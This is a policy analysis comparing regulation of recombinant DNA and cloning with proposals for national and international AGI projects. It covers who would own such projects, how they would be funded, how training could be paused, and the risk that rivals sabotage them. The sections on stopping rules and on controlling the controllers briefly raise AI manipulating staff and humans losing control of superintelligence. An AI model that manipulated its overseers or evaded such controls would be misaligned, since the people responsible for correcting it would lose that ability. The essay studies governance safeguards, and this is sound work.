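A federal law looked likely in early 1977. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1977), people nearly agreed that there should be one, and the open questions were its scope and strictness. But none of the bills in the Congress of 1977–78 became law. Fredrickson counted 12 of them. Spivak, Cohen and Adashi (2017), in *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context*, counted 14, including some with prison terms and one with a $50,000 fine.

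The most visible opponents of the bills to regulate recombinant DNA research were scientists, including some who had raised the alarm. Investors had little to do with stopping the bills. By April 1977, Berg, Cohen and others had concluded that they had vastly overstated the danger, according to *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an article in Reason, a magazine hostile to the bills. In June, 137 delegates at a scientific conference signed a letter against Senator Edward Kennedy's bill. Kennedy wanted an 11-member national commission that included six non-biologists, according to Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*.

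Universities also quarrelled with local government. Harvard wanted a federal law, provided that it overrode stricter local rules like those in Cambridge. Harvard and two other universities formed Friends of DNA, which hired a lobbyist and sent a newsletter to about 75 universities. The chairman of a House committee asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a new bill. Kennedy insisted that cities should be free to set stricter rules. Supporters of a law thus spent much of 1978 fighting over who would control it. By June, Chira reported, Kennedy was rumoured to be losing interest in his own bill.

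The federal bills were mainly meant to cover private companies, which the NIH had no authority over. When the bills failed, companies remained free of federal rules on recombinant DNA just as those companies were becoming important.

### Did evidence or money loosen the rules?

The NIH's advisory committee began rewriting the guidelines in January 1977. Fredrickson admitted that the molecular biologists who wrote the first version should have consulted experts on infection, who understood how unlikely the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to start an epidemic. The new guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979. They exempted many experiments, reduced the precautions for others and allowed for the eventual abolition of the rules. In the same revision, the government added more members of the public to the committee.

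Meanwhile, in April 1976, Boyer and Robert Swanson, a young venture capitalist, founded Genentech to make medicines with recombinant DNA. The guidelines required a P4 laboratory for cloning the natural human insulin gene but did not restrict artificial genes in the same way, so Genentech's partners built one from chemicals. In September 1978 the company announced that its bacteria had made human insulin, and the drug company Eli Lilly signed a contract with Genentech.

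Other groups in the insulin race were less careful about the rules. In early 1977 a researcher at UCSF cloned the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. The laboratory discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the clones for a while before destroying them. A writer who spent about three months in Boyer's laboratory at that time found that among its young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

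In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that inventors could patent new life forms. *Recombinant DNA* (Yih, 1980) described the flurry of publicity and investment around the technology that autumn. In October, Genentech sold shares to the public at $35 each. The price passed $80 within an hour, although insulin made by bacteria would not go on sale for another two years.

Historians disagree about which of these developments mattered most. According to the National Library of Medicine, scientists gained experience and found the dangers minimal. Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, argues that the issue was settled "through the exertion of social interests", including those of governments, corporations and scientists, rather than by solving the technical problems. Yi also thinks efforts to commercialise gene cloning helped relax the guidelines.

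The dates suggest that expert opinion changed first. The committee started its revision 20 months before the insulin announcement and nearly four years before Genentech's offering. But scientists competing to publish had a reason to want looser rules even without money at stake. The evidence for loosening them was also thinner than the confident accounts imply. Jonathan King, an MIT biologist, complained in 1978 that the NIH was weakening its guidelines "without any scientific criteria whatsoever". When the agency published its proposal in September 1977, opponents were still suing to block an experiment meant to measure the risk, and a court did not rule for the government until March 1978. The experts' judgement turned out to be right. Money probably had more effect afterwards, when it gave companies, universities and cities a reason not to tighten the rules again.

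### Companies that wanted the local law

Cambridge still had its law after the national debate ended, partly because a company helped to restore it. In 1980, Biogen, a biotechnology firm that Gilbert had helped to found, wanted to open a laboratory near Harvard and MIT. The city had accidentally repealed its ordinance two years earlier. Biogen could have kept quiet about this, but it worked with officials on a new version, which the council passed 8–1 in 1981. The company accepted inspections and agreed to pay the costs of compliance, but it refused an annual review of its permit because the city could then have closed an expensive plant in any year.

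Scheffler argues that firms came to value predictable rules more than lenient ones. A competitor, the Genetics Institute, first tried to set up in neighbouring Somerville, which had no ordinance. It met 200 worried residents there, and a board refused it a permit. By 2024 ninety communities in the Boston area had rules on recombinant DNA. But the firms had helped to write the rules they supported, and those rules let them expand. Vellucci himself dropped his opposition for the sake of jobs and taxes. Before one hearing in 1982 he privately warned the head of the Genetics Institute that he would "roast" him in public, but told him not to worry.

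### Dolly and the cost of a ban

In February 1997 British scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, the first mammal cloned from the cell of an adult animal. People at once asked whether humans would be next. On 4 March President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning. Congress had already added a clause to a 1996 budget law that barred the use of federal research money to create human embryos, by cloning or otherwise.

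At least 45 countries have since outlawed cloning in some form, according to Spivak and colleagues. As many as 17 US states have done the same. The House of Representatives passed bills for a national ban in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate acted on neither.

Banning the birth of cloned babies was easy because almost nobody had planned to make money from it. Scientists told Congress in 1997 that there was no need for the procedure in humans. Governments could prohibit it without closing factories or cancelling contracts, and they had little reason to fear that a rival country would grow rich by allowing it. Insulin was different because diabetics already bought it from companies that extracted it from animals.

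Cloning human embryos to obtain stem cells also differed from cloning to make babies, because researchers hoped to develop treatments from the cells. Many of the American bills did not distinguish between the two. Spivak and colleagues list the failure to agree on this distinction among the likely reasons why no ban passed, along with low demand for cloning, general dislike of regulation and a sincere belief that cloning should be legal. The same disagreement had defeated a ban at the United Nations. So even in the case that looks most favourable to prohibition, proposed bans met opposition where they would have meant giving up treatments that people hoped for.

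The restriction on federal money was much more durable. Congress has to renew it every year, but a president who objects must veto a whole spending bill to get rid of it. In December 2015 Congress used the same device to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to alter the genes that people pass on to their children. A rule can also survive through neglect. In 1979 federally funded research on in vitro fertilisation required approval from an ethics board. The government let the board lapse but kept the requirement, so no such research could go ahead until the Clinton administration.

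### Alarm at a success and alarm at an accident

On 4 June 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of genetically engineered bacteria down a sink in Cambridge. Residents had feared something close to this in 1976, and the incident revived their worries for a time. Biogen's president had to sample water from the sewers. But nobody fell ill, and the company opened its new plant the following year. The incident caused less trouble than a mere plan for a laboratory had in 1976, before the city had rules for such work and before biotechnology firms offered it jobs and tax revenue.

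A harmful accident is harder to get past than an alarming success. After the Exxon Valdez spill, anyone could see oil on the beaches, whereas alarm at a success depends on forecasts of harm, which experts can revise. In 1977 the forecasters changed their minds, and politicians who had relied on them lost their best witnesses. A success also makes its benefits visible. The frog experiment that led to the Berg letter had already led Stanford to think about a patent, so the people who would later resist strict rules were organising at the same time as the people who wanted them.

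This kind of alarm is therefore most likely to become law when a government body can act quickly, before the experts are reassured or the research becomes profitable. The Cambridge council already had the legal power and passed an ordinance eight months after a newspaper story. Congress had to create new powers and decide who would hold them, and it had not passed a law after two years.

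## Plans for a single American project

A single national project would give the American government the kind of control over AI that it had over atomic energy until 1954. Versions of the idea have circulated in Washington and Silicon Valley since 2024. Some supporters want the government in charge so that the country can win an AI race, and others want someone to have the authority to slow development.

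### Who would own it and who would pay

On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, published its annual report with 32 recommendations. The first was to create a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, according to MeriTalk. The commission defined AGI as systems that match or beat people in every cognitive domain and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", which comes close to superintelligence. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the aim was to surpass anything China had created. *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI* reported that the commission stressed partnerships with companies but offered no specific investment strategy.

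Five months earlier Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, had published a widely read series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. One of them, *IV. The Project*, is mainly a forecast. He thought it "an insane proposition" that Washington would let a start-up develop superintelligence, and he expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. He also expected the AI companies to merge more or less voluntarily, and thought their relationship with the Pentagon might resemble Boeing's.

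Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the firm Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists for a much more detailed plan, *America’s Superintelligence Project* (2025).

| | The commission | Aschenbrenner | Harris and Harris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Left open, apart from partnerships with companies | A joint venture of AI companies, cloud providers and the government | A public-private partnership that the Energy Department oversees |
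| Funding | Congress | Congress, which spends trillions on chips and power | Investors pay for more capable AI; the government pays for security, control and oversight |
| Security | Not specified | Vetted and monitored researchers at a secure site; state protection for data centres | A new data centre in a remote area, and operations against rival projects |
| Trigger | Competition with China | Frightening AI demonstrations, or proof of Chinese spying | None; preparation should start before the need is obvious |

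Harris and Harris wanted to keep private investors because of the cost. The Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4 per cent of American output at their peaks, or about $100 billion a year in today's economy, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Analysts expected the largest cloud companies to spend three times that on infrastructure in 2025, mostly for AI. Harris and Harris wrote that this spending was equal to almost a fifth of the federal discretionary budget, and thought a secure national project would cost significantly more.

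Under Harris and Harris's plan, the project would sell any model it judged safe to sell and pass the profits to the original investors, possibly based on what each company was worth when they merged. This would remove much of the shareholders' reason to fight a takeover. Congress did not face shareholder opposition of this kind in 1946. But the project would then have products to sell and investors who expected profits, so a long pause would still cost those investors money. Harris and Harris also warned that the companies might end up controlling their regulator.

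### Security and the timing of alarm

In November 2024, Harris and Harris toured a data centre with former special forces operators. One of them judged that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of the $2 billion site. The site's head of security estimated that repairs would take at least six months. Many of the parts these sites need, such as transformers, come from China, and some could contain hidden means of sabotage.

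Harris and Harris also say that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because much of the evidence comes from anonymous interviews and the published text has long redactions. If they are right, the American lead is much smaller than it looks, and a company that hurries ahead also helps China advance.

Teams that studied whether existing data centres could be made secure enough had tentatively concluded that they could not. A project would therefore need a new site, and construction and electrical transformers take years. This is a serious problem if the government starts the project only after a crisis. Aschenbrenner expects Washington to act late but massively, as it did in early 2020, when Congress went from ignoring Covid to spending more than a tenth of national output on it within weeks. The events he has in mind,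 such as an AI that helps novices make biological weapons, are focusing events in Birkland's sense. Harris and Harris agree that Congress would probably pay for a whole project only after a shock of this kind, but they think it would then be too late to build one securely.

### Racing, and racing in order to be careful

The commission simply proposed a race. Aschenbrenner also wants the United States to win, but partly so that it can "spend some of our lead" on solving safety problems. A merged project could do this without falling behind a domestic competitor.

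Harris and Harris put more conditions on speed. They want security in place before research speeds up. Until researchers know how to control a broad superintelligence, Harris and Harris would have the project build the narrowest tools that could preserve the American advantage. They also want far better intelligence about Chinese AI, because it might let the United States choose not to build superintelligence, an option it lacks at present.

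Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development, but asks how to make such a project less dangerous if it does. She argues that the project's leaders should keep checking whether they are on track to control systems smarter than people, and should be willing to abandon rapid development if they are not.

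The racing project and the careful one would look much alike, with the same data centre, guards and researchers. They would differ the first time a delay for safety put the American lead at risk. Aschenbrenner imagines officials with ambiguous safety measurements who are considering delaying the next training run by three months when they learn from intelligence reports that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. He wants a serious chain of command to make that decision, but he gives no rule for making it. A project that Congress had funded to beat China would probably go ahead with the training run.

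### The Defense Production Act

The government might be able to centralise AI by taking control of computing power, without buying any companies. The Defense Production Act is a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that this includes making companies accept contracts and controlling the distribution of materials, services and facilities. If the government claimed enough of the advanced chips for its own project, nobody else could train a frontier model. She adds that a literal reading of the Act seems to allow this, but that people dispute whether it would work in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

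Presidents have used the Act on AI only in much milder ways. In January 2024 the Biden administration used it to make developers report their safety tests (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). The requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It did not make companies run any particular test, and it ended in January 2025 when President Trump revoked the order behind it. Hastings-Woodhouse calls that order the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI development.

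In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to go much further with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's military contract prohibited using the models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that officials gave the company until Friday to agree, or they might invoke the Act. An expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* said that no government had ever used the Act to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, thought that whether the Act applied depended on exactly what the government demanded, and that the law's ambiguities could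 help either side. By Friday, according to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the threat and instead declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain.

The dispute therefore left the reach of the Act unsettled. It also showed that compelling AI companies does not necessarily make them more careful, since the Pentagon wanted to remove restrictions the developer had imposed. In September 2026 President Trump said the Act and other existing laws already allowed him to rein in dangerous AI. Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, noted that nobody had tested these laws on frontier models and that the Act was due to expire in December. A government that wanted to monopolise computing power for years would need a new law to give it a firmer legal basis.

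### Rules for stopping

Hastings-Woodhouse gives the most detailed account of how a government project could stop itself. Technical staff would report on their models at regular intervals, each time computing power increased by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability listed as dangerous. Urgent warnings could travel through something like CRITIC, the American system for alerting the president to threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

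Any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could halt a training run through one designated colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can pull a cord to stop production. The person who called the halt might have to justify it in writing within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The president could also order an immediate halt, for example during a diplomatic crisis. A spy could abuse the system to delay the project, but the approval required for longer pauses would limit the delay.

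Starting again, or moving to a new stage, would be harder than stopping. The project would need permission from a board of civilian technical experts, whose authority would come from Congress:

- before training begins;
- after the main training, before the model is refined;
- before the project's own staff use the model, for instance to speed up research;
- before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power.

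Each time, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. Similarly, American nuclear regulation requires a reactor's designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. The team estimating the risks would be independent of the people responsible for reducing them. The Atomic Energy Commission had no such separation when it approved the reactor near Detroit against its experts' advice.

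Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. If the board followed her rules strictly, the project might stop early and stay stopped for a long time. Advocates of caution want this, but a president who had promised to beat China would be under great pressure to replace the board or lower its standards.

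### Would rivals attack it?

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that other countries would not allow a Manhattan Project for superintelligence to finish. They point out that satellites could easily see the site. China would expect the project to end in either American domination or an American loss of control, and could not be confident of surviving either, so it would sabotage the project. It might begin with spies and hackers who quietly spoil training runs, then move to open cyberattacks on cooling or power systems, and in the extreme case fire missiles at the data centre. Putting the site underground would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

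"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each power can disable the other's most dangerous AI project, which deters both from seeking a monopoly. The paper argues that this threat could postpone superintelligence without lengthy treaty negotiations and would give governments leverage to demand inspections. This is another possible route to slow development, with foreign governments restraining the project.

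Harris and Harris reply that leaving the work to private companies provokes China as well. They expect that if an American company came close to superintelligence, China would steal the model, sabotage the company's data centres and finish the work itself. They are probably right that a private race carries much of the same risk. However, their plan includes operations to delay Chinese AI, starting on the first day, and these would make retaliation more likely.

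Deterrence by sabotage may not be stable either. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that sabotage would slow progress but not halt it permanently, and would risk military escalation. If AI projects became very hard to hack, missiles would be the only threat left. Taiwan, which China claims, makes most advanced chips, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

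### Who would control the controllers?

A successful project would give very few people extraordinary power. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that if superintelligence can defeat foreign armies, the people who control it will have the same advantage over the rest of their own country. A coup would become far more likely, and a rushed, secret project would leave little room for public oversight.

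Aschenbrenner answers that private control would be worse, since a chief executive with a superintelligence could overthrow the government. Laws, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders already prevent the American military from seizing power, although it has the means. He also suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials. But he notes in a footnote that a company boss would not need employees' cooperation for a coup, because AI would have replaced most of them. The same is true of the head of a government project. A general's refusal matters because armies need people to carry out orders, and this protection weakens once machines do the work.

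Harris and Harris therefore want checks in place before they are needed, partly modelled on the rules for nuclear weapons. Several people would have to approve major decisions independently. If an AI became persuasive enough, no team member would be allowed to use it alone. They admit that such checks take time and that secrecy limits how many people can take part, so a race would create pressure to spend less time on checks and involve fewer people.

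The state also lacks the people to run the project. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists whom Harris and Harris interviewed, including some in government, thought the state would handle the daily work badly because frontier AI moves too fast for it. They propose that companies do the research while the government supervises and closely monitors security, AI control and the chain of command.

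This only partly solves the staffing problem, because supervisors need to know what is going on. Researchers and officials told Harris and Harris that some companies filter what the government hears through their policy teams. Harris and Harris propose letting the supervisors talk directly and constantly to the technical staff, and protecting whistleblowers. Strict security would also make recruitment harder. A large share of the researchers at American AI companies are Chinese nationals, so excluding them would deprive the project of many of its best people, while including them would mean relying heavily on vetting. If the companies did all the research, they could threaten to stop work, as the reactor builders did in 1957.

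### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue mainly from the assumptions of those who want to race. They say a race makes sense only if the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage and governments know this. But under those assumptions, a rival has good reason to attack before the project is finished. Losing control of the system would also be catastrophic, because by assumption no army could defeat it. Loss of control would be more likely too, since a decisive advantage probably requires AI to improve extremely quickly, which leaves little time to develop controls. A country that avoided both dangers could still lose its democracy to whoever ran the project.

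They conclude that two governments facing this choice are in a trust dilemma. In their example, each gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Each government prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each would race whatever the other did.

The amount of trust needed follows from these numbers. If a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* points on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is greater than one in nine. But the numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on how much a country gains by racing while its rival holds back. If it gained 12 points instead of 2, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. People who expect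 the United States to control its superintelligence and remain a democracy will value that gain much more highly than Katzke and Futerman do.

Katzke and Futerman give another example, in which waiting looks worse than building. Suppose American officials see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they do not. If they consider both outcomes equally bad, they will build it. They would wait only if something, such as reliable inspections, reduced the second risk below 10 per cent.

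The two sides therefore disagree mostly about verification. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. This is doubtful, because a data centre can serve both purposes. Harris and Harris report that no national security professional they spoke to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously, and that tamper-proof monitoring built into chips is years away. They still want the project to help develop such monitoring. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

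None of this rules out a slow national project. Katzke and Futerman object to racing, and a government that had brought its own AI work under control could promise restraint more credibly.

### The Genesis Mission

By early December 2026 the United States had no project of the kind Aschenbrenner predicted, although his deadline had not passed. The closest project in name is the Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in November 2025. The Energy Department leads the mission, which aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The mission combines the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI in a single system (Department of Energy web page, *Artificial Intelligence*).

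In October 2026 the Energy Department counted 297 projects in the Genesis Mission's first year. The announcement, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, uses "Super Intelligence" as the government does, to mean AI in general. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) puts the new awards for larger projects at $159 million, about one two-thousandth of what the big cloud companies were expected to spend on infrastructure in 2025.

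Frontier developers take part as partners and suppliers. On the day of those awards, the White House announced that 11 companies had promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that $1 billion came from the chip maker Nvidia, $500 million from its competitor AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. Anthropic and Google also contributed. Among the first 278 teams to receive awards, companies outnumbered universities, national laboratories and non-profits.

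Genesis is therefore a research programme that uses AI, and these arrangements give officials no power to inspect a company's unreleased models or halt its training runs. It may still be useful preparation for a national project. Harris and Harris chose the Energy Department as the most likely overseer of such a project even though it had little experience with the computers that train modern AI, and Genesis gives its staff a chance to learn. But the department is learning as a customer, on computing power that the companies provide, so inspecting those companies would be awkward.

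## Plans for an international project

An American national project could slow down only its own work, so several designs would bring in other countries as partners or at least as shareholders.

The best-known idea is a "CERN for AI". The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wants Europe to build one. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues worked out the cost in *CERN for AI*, and Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) designed the institution in *Building CERN for AI*. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, sketches an American-led version in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*.

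Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes a coalition of democracies that would build AGI together, with the United States holding just over half the votes. In Bostrom's Open Global Investment model, private companies would build AGI under government rules, and people almost anywhere could buy shares.

| | European CERN for AI | American-led CERN for AI | Coalition of democracies | Open Global Investment |
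|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | EU and European Economic Area countries, Britain, Switzerland, Canada | The US and close allies first, eventually every country | The US, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany; others can buy in | Anyone who buys shares |
| Budget | €30–35 billion over three years | No figure | No figure; members invest | No figure; mostly private money |
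| Votes | One representative per government; investment partly determines voting weight | Undecided | In proportion to equity, with 52% for the US | Depend on the class of share |
| Profits | Go back into research or to the members | Undecided | Follow equity, with a tenth for countries that keep the rules | Go to shareholders, after tax |
| Existing companies | Carry on; may advise, co-fund and license models | Pool their work step by step | Compete for the project's contracts | Do the work themselves |
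| Main reason to join | Independence from foreign AI | Shared expertise; protection from harsher regulation | Shared costs, talent and chip supplies | Profit and some influence |

Brundage and Forethought both want their projects to go on to superintelligence. The European designers aim for general-purpose AI that people can trust.

### Which developers the rules would cover

The European laboratory would not restrain anyone outside it, including American companies, and neither the United States nor China would be a founding member. Juijn and colleagues argue for it largely on economic and security grounds. If Europe has no advanced AI of its own, foreign suppliers could raise their prices or cut it off. The laboratory would run three to ten research programmes on neglected approaches to reliable AI, such as systems that provably stay within set limits, rather than copy the American companies.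 A breakthrough might make everyone's AI safer, but until then the laboratory would be another competitor in AI development.

Chatham House, a London policy institute, discusses a narrower version that would do only safety research. Companies would find it easier to accept because it would not compete with them. But it would depend on them for access to their best models, and they would want to keep much of the necessary information secret.

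Brundage hopes to merge the leading projects. Companies and countries would first develop secure chips and data centres together, then pool their safety research and agree on a plan for building more capable models. They would combine their efforts to take AI far beyond human level only after these steps, and would then distribute the benefits around the world. If safety research fell behind, the members could slow down, but only for as long as their lead over outsiders allowed.

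Forethought would also ban members from training a model with more than 10^27 computing operations unless the project approved it and checked that the model could not do much AI research. The project could change this threshold, which is ten times the one in the Biden administration's reporting rule. Countries that obeyed the ban without joining would receive some of the profits and access to some models, while countries that broke it would lose all AI-related trade. The aim is to give the project a temporary monopoly so that it could slow down during recursive self-improvement. Forethought argues that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable.

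This comes closest to removing the penalty for waiting, but it works on China only if China joins or fears losing the trade. The draft treaty would let China join, though not as a founder. If China refused, the coalition would rely heavily on its control over chip production. Brundage admits his plan might fail as the Baruch Plan did, but he points out that a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies an essential machine for making advanced chips. He also expects China may compete more directly in computing power within several years, so this advantage may not last.

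Bostrom notes that none of these models would prevent rival projects without further measures. Intelsat, for example, did not stop the Soviet Union and other socialist countries from building a competing satellite system, Intersputnik. Bostrom's own model could have one AGI company or several, and he does not favour either option. If the United States wanted only one company, it could refuse licences to all the others and press foreign governments to ban competitors.

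### Who could stop the work

In the European laboratory, a board of government representatives would have to approve any major increase in the scale of its models. Petropoulos and colleagues want major decisions to require a weighted supermajority, perhaps with a European Commission representative to break ties. CERN's voting system is simpler, since every member state has one vote and a simple majority decides. The board would appoint the laboratory's director and could replace them, but it would not handle daily management. Companies could only advise. The board would have real supervisory power, but only over the laboratory's own work.

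In Forethought's coalition, the United States could win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or choosing which company builds it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The eight founders other than the United States would hold 15 per cent of the equity. If every share carried a vote, the nine founders would have 67 per cent of the votes, just over two-thirds. If one disagreed, the rest would need support from countries that joined later.

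Forethought's list of major decisions does not include a pause in training. Adopting a policy on when it is safe to build more capable models would require two-thirds of the votes, but the United States could set the pace in any case the policy did not cover. The other founders could intervene more crudely, using kill switches in the data centres that the leaders of every founding country could access. Forethought concedes that the United States might not tolerate this. It suggests letting each founder own a fraction of the chips and destroy only its own, so that a small country could slow the project without ending it.

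Brundage has not settled the voting rules. He wants higher-stakes decisions to require approval from more people, and he warns that a country with a secret AI project could use its votes to delay the joint one. He suggests leaving some decisions to people chosen at random, since they would have no company or government to favour.

Under Open Global Investment, the host government keeps its ordinary power to make laws. It could block a dangerous product or halt development of more advanced models until they met safety standards. But Bostrom thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow if AI improved very quickly. He suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, government staff inside the company, or a permanent oversight board.

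Bostrom's protections for investors could interfere with this supervision. To make it harder for the United States to seize the company, the company might put data centres abroad and hold some of its intellectual property through foreign companies. That would also make it harder for the United States to close the company in an emergency. Bostrom also wants influential people in many countries to own shares, so that they will oppose confiscation, but these shareholders would also have reason to oppose a long pause. They might accept a pause more readily if there were only one company, because it would not lose customers to a competitor.

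### A plan that suits the companies

Brundage now thinks the biggest obstacle to a CERN for AI is the lack of a detailed plan that answers doubts about its feasibility, above all about whether it would suit companies and countries. After a lecture at Berkeley, he had told a student that the idea was controversial because it could go against some parties' interests, but he later decided that this answer was wrong.

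Brundage gives companies several reasons to take part. Governments alarmed by reckless development might otherwise nationalise them or regulate them out of existence. Joining could also bring prestige, and some suppliers would gain new customers. To reduce the risk of going first, one company might commit 1 per cent of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3 per cent. Alternatively, companies could sign a contract that takes effect only when enough others have signed, which is a good answer to the fear of being the only one to wait. However, he leaves open how the members would sell what they developed, and investors would ask about that first.

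The more detailed plans do not offer terms that suit the leading companies either. Forethought has drafted a treaty under which companies could buy non-voting equity in the project and bid for its contracts. A company that lost the bidding could not train frontier models without the project's permission, so it might lose its main business. The European plan avoids this conflict by not restricting foreign companies, so it cannot slow them down. As Brundage says, vague proposals will not win companies over, but companies can also see from a detailed proposal what they would lose.

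Bostrom asks the least of existing owners. They would keep their property, and the government would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. In one illustration, ordinary shares carry one vote each, while two other classes carry 10 and 1,000. Anyone could buy ordinary shares, but only citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI might be able to buy the others. No single foreign country could own more than a set share of the company, perhaps 20 per cent.

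Bostrom considers this model fairer than an American national project, which would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's people from ownership. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. He gets about 0.96 for a project that all Americans own equally, and estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's share ownership today. His model is less unequal by this measure, but both figures indicate extreme inequality, and people in poor countries would have very little say. Other governments might also prefer a body like Intelsat, because the United States would collect most of the tax on an American company's profits.

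### How soon each plan could start

Bostrom's main practical claim is that his model, Open Global Investment, suits short timelines, in which AGI is only a few years away. A project modelled on the Manhattan Project would need enormous public funding. One modelled on CERN would need this too, as well as protection against spies among staff from many countries. One modelled on Intelsat would need a treaty, and many governments might struggle to pay for their share. Setting up an international agency could take years or decades. Open Global Investment could begin at once, because the companies, shareholders and relevant corporate law already exist.

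The European designers would partly address this problem by setting up their laboratory as a joint undertaking, a type of public-private body that EU law already allows. EuroHPC, the joint undertaking that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, started work ten months after it was proposed. But a project that included the United States could not simply use EU law, and Forethought's coalition would need a new treaty.

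Bostrom is probably right that his model can start quickly, but that is mainly because it changes so little. The parts that would let a government slow the work, such as a safety framework and close oversight of the companies, would still take time to set up. If AGI arrived within a year or two, most of them might be missing.

### Ahead, level or behind

Whether the United States would join an international project depends partly on how well it expects to do alone. Under Forethought's terms it would receive 52 per cent of the profits. If it cares only about money, and we ignore the cost of the work, the choice depends on two probabilities: *p*, that the United States would be first on its own, and *q*, that the joint project would be first. Going alone is worth *p* times the total profits, and joining is worth 0.52*q* times the same amount. Joining is therefore worth more only if *q* is greater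 than *p*/0.52, so the allies would have to nearly double America's chance of success. The probabilities in this table are only illustrative.

| | Ahead | Level | Behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being first alone | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| Chance the joint project would need | 173%, which is impossible | 96% | 38% |
| What the US gives up | Almost half of profits it could expect to keep; sole control of the result | Half the prize if it would have won; sole control | Little that it expected to win |
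| What the US gains | More time for safety; secure chip supplies | Foreign money and engineers; possibly a clear lead | A share of a prize it would probably have lost |

A country that is ahead has no financial reason to join, so the case for joining rests on safety. Suppose the joint project is certain to succeed and perfectly safe, while the American one has a 90 per cent chance of being first if no catastrophe happens. If a catastrophe would only wipe out the profits, the United States should join only if it puts the risk of catastrophe from going alone above 42 per cent. If the harm would be ten times the value of the whole prize, a risk of 3.5 per cent is enough. American officials who agree on the odds could therefore still disagree about joining if they differ on how bad a catastrophe would be.

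Allies could also make going alone less attractive to the United States. Forethought suggests that they could threaten to withhold chip-making machines, sell them to China, or build a competing project together, as European countries built Airbus to compete with Boeing. Forethought recognises that these threats are hard to believe at present, but thinks governments would behave very differently if they believed that superintelligence was close and that being left out could mean losing all their power. The threats would also not need to be very credible, because the United States would keep most of the control under Forethought's plan.

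If the United States were level with China, the joint project would bring it useful partners, but the race would continue as long as China stayed outside. If the United States were behind, it would be more eager to join, but its partners would have less reason to give it 52 per cent. The country in the lead would have little reason to join on any terms. Agreement should therefore be easiest while nobody knows who will win.

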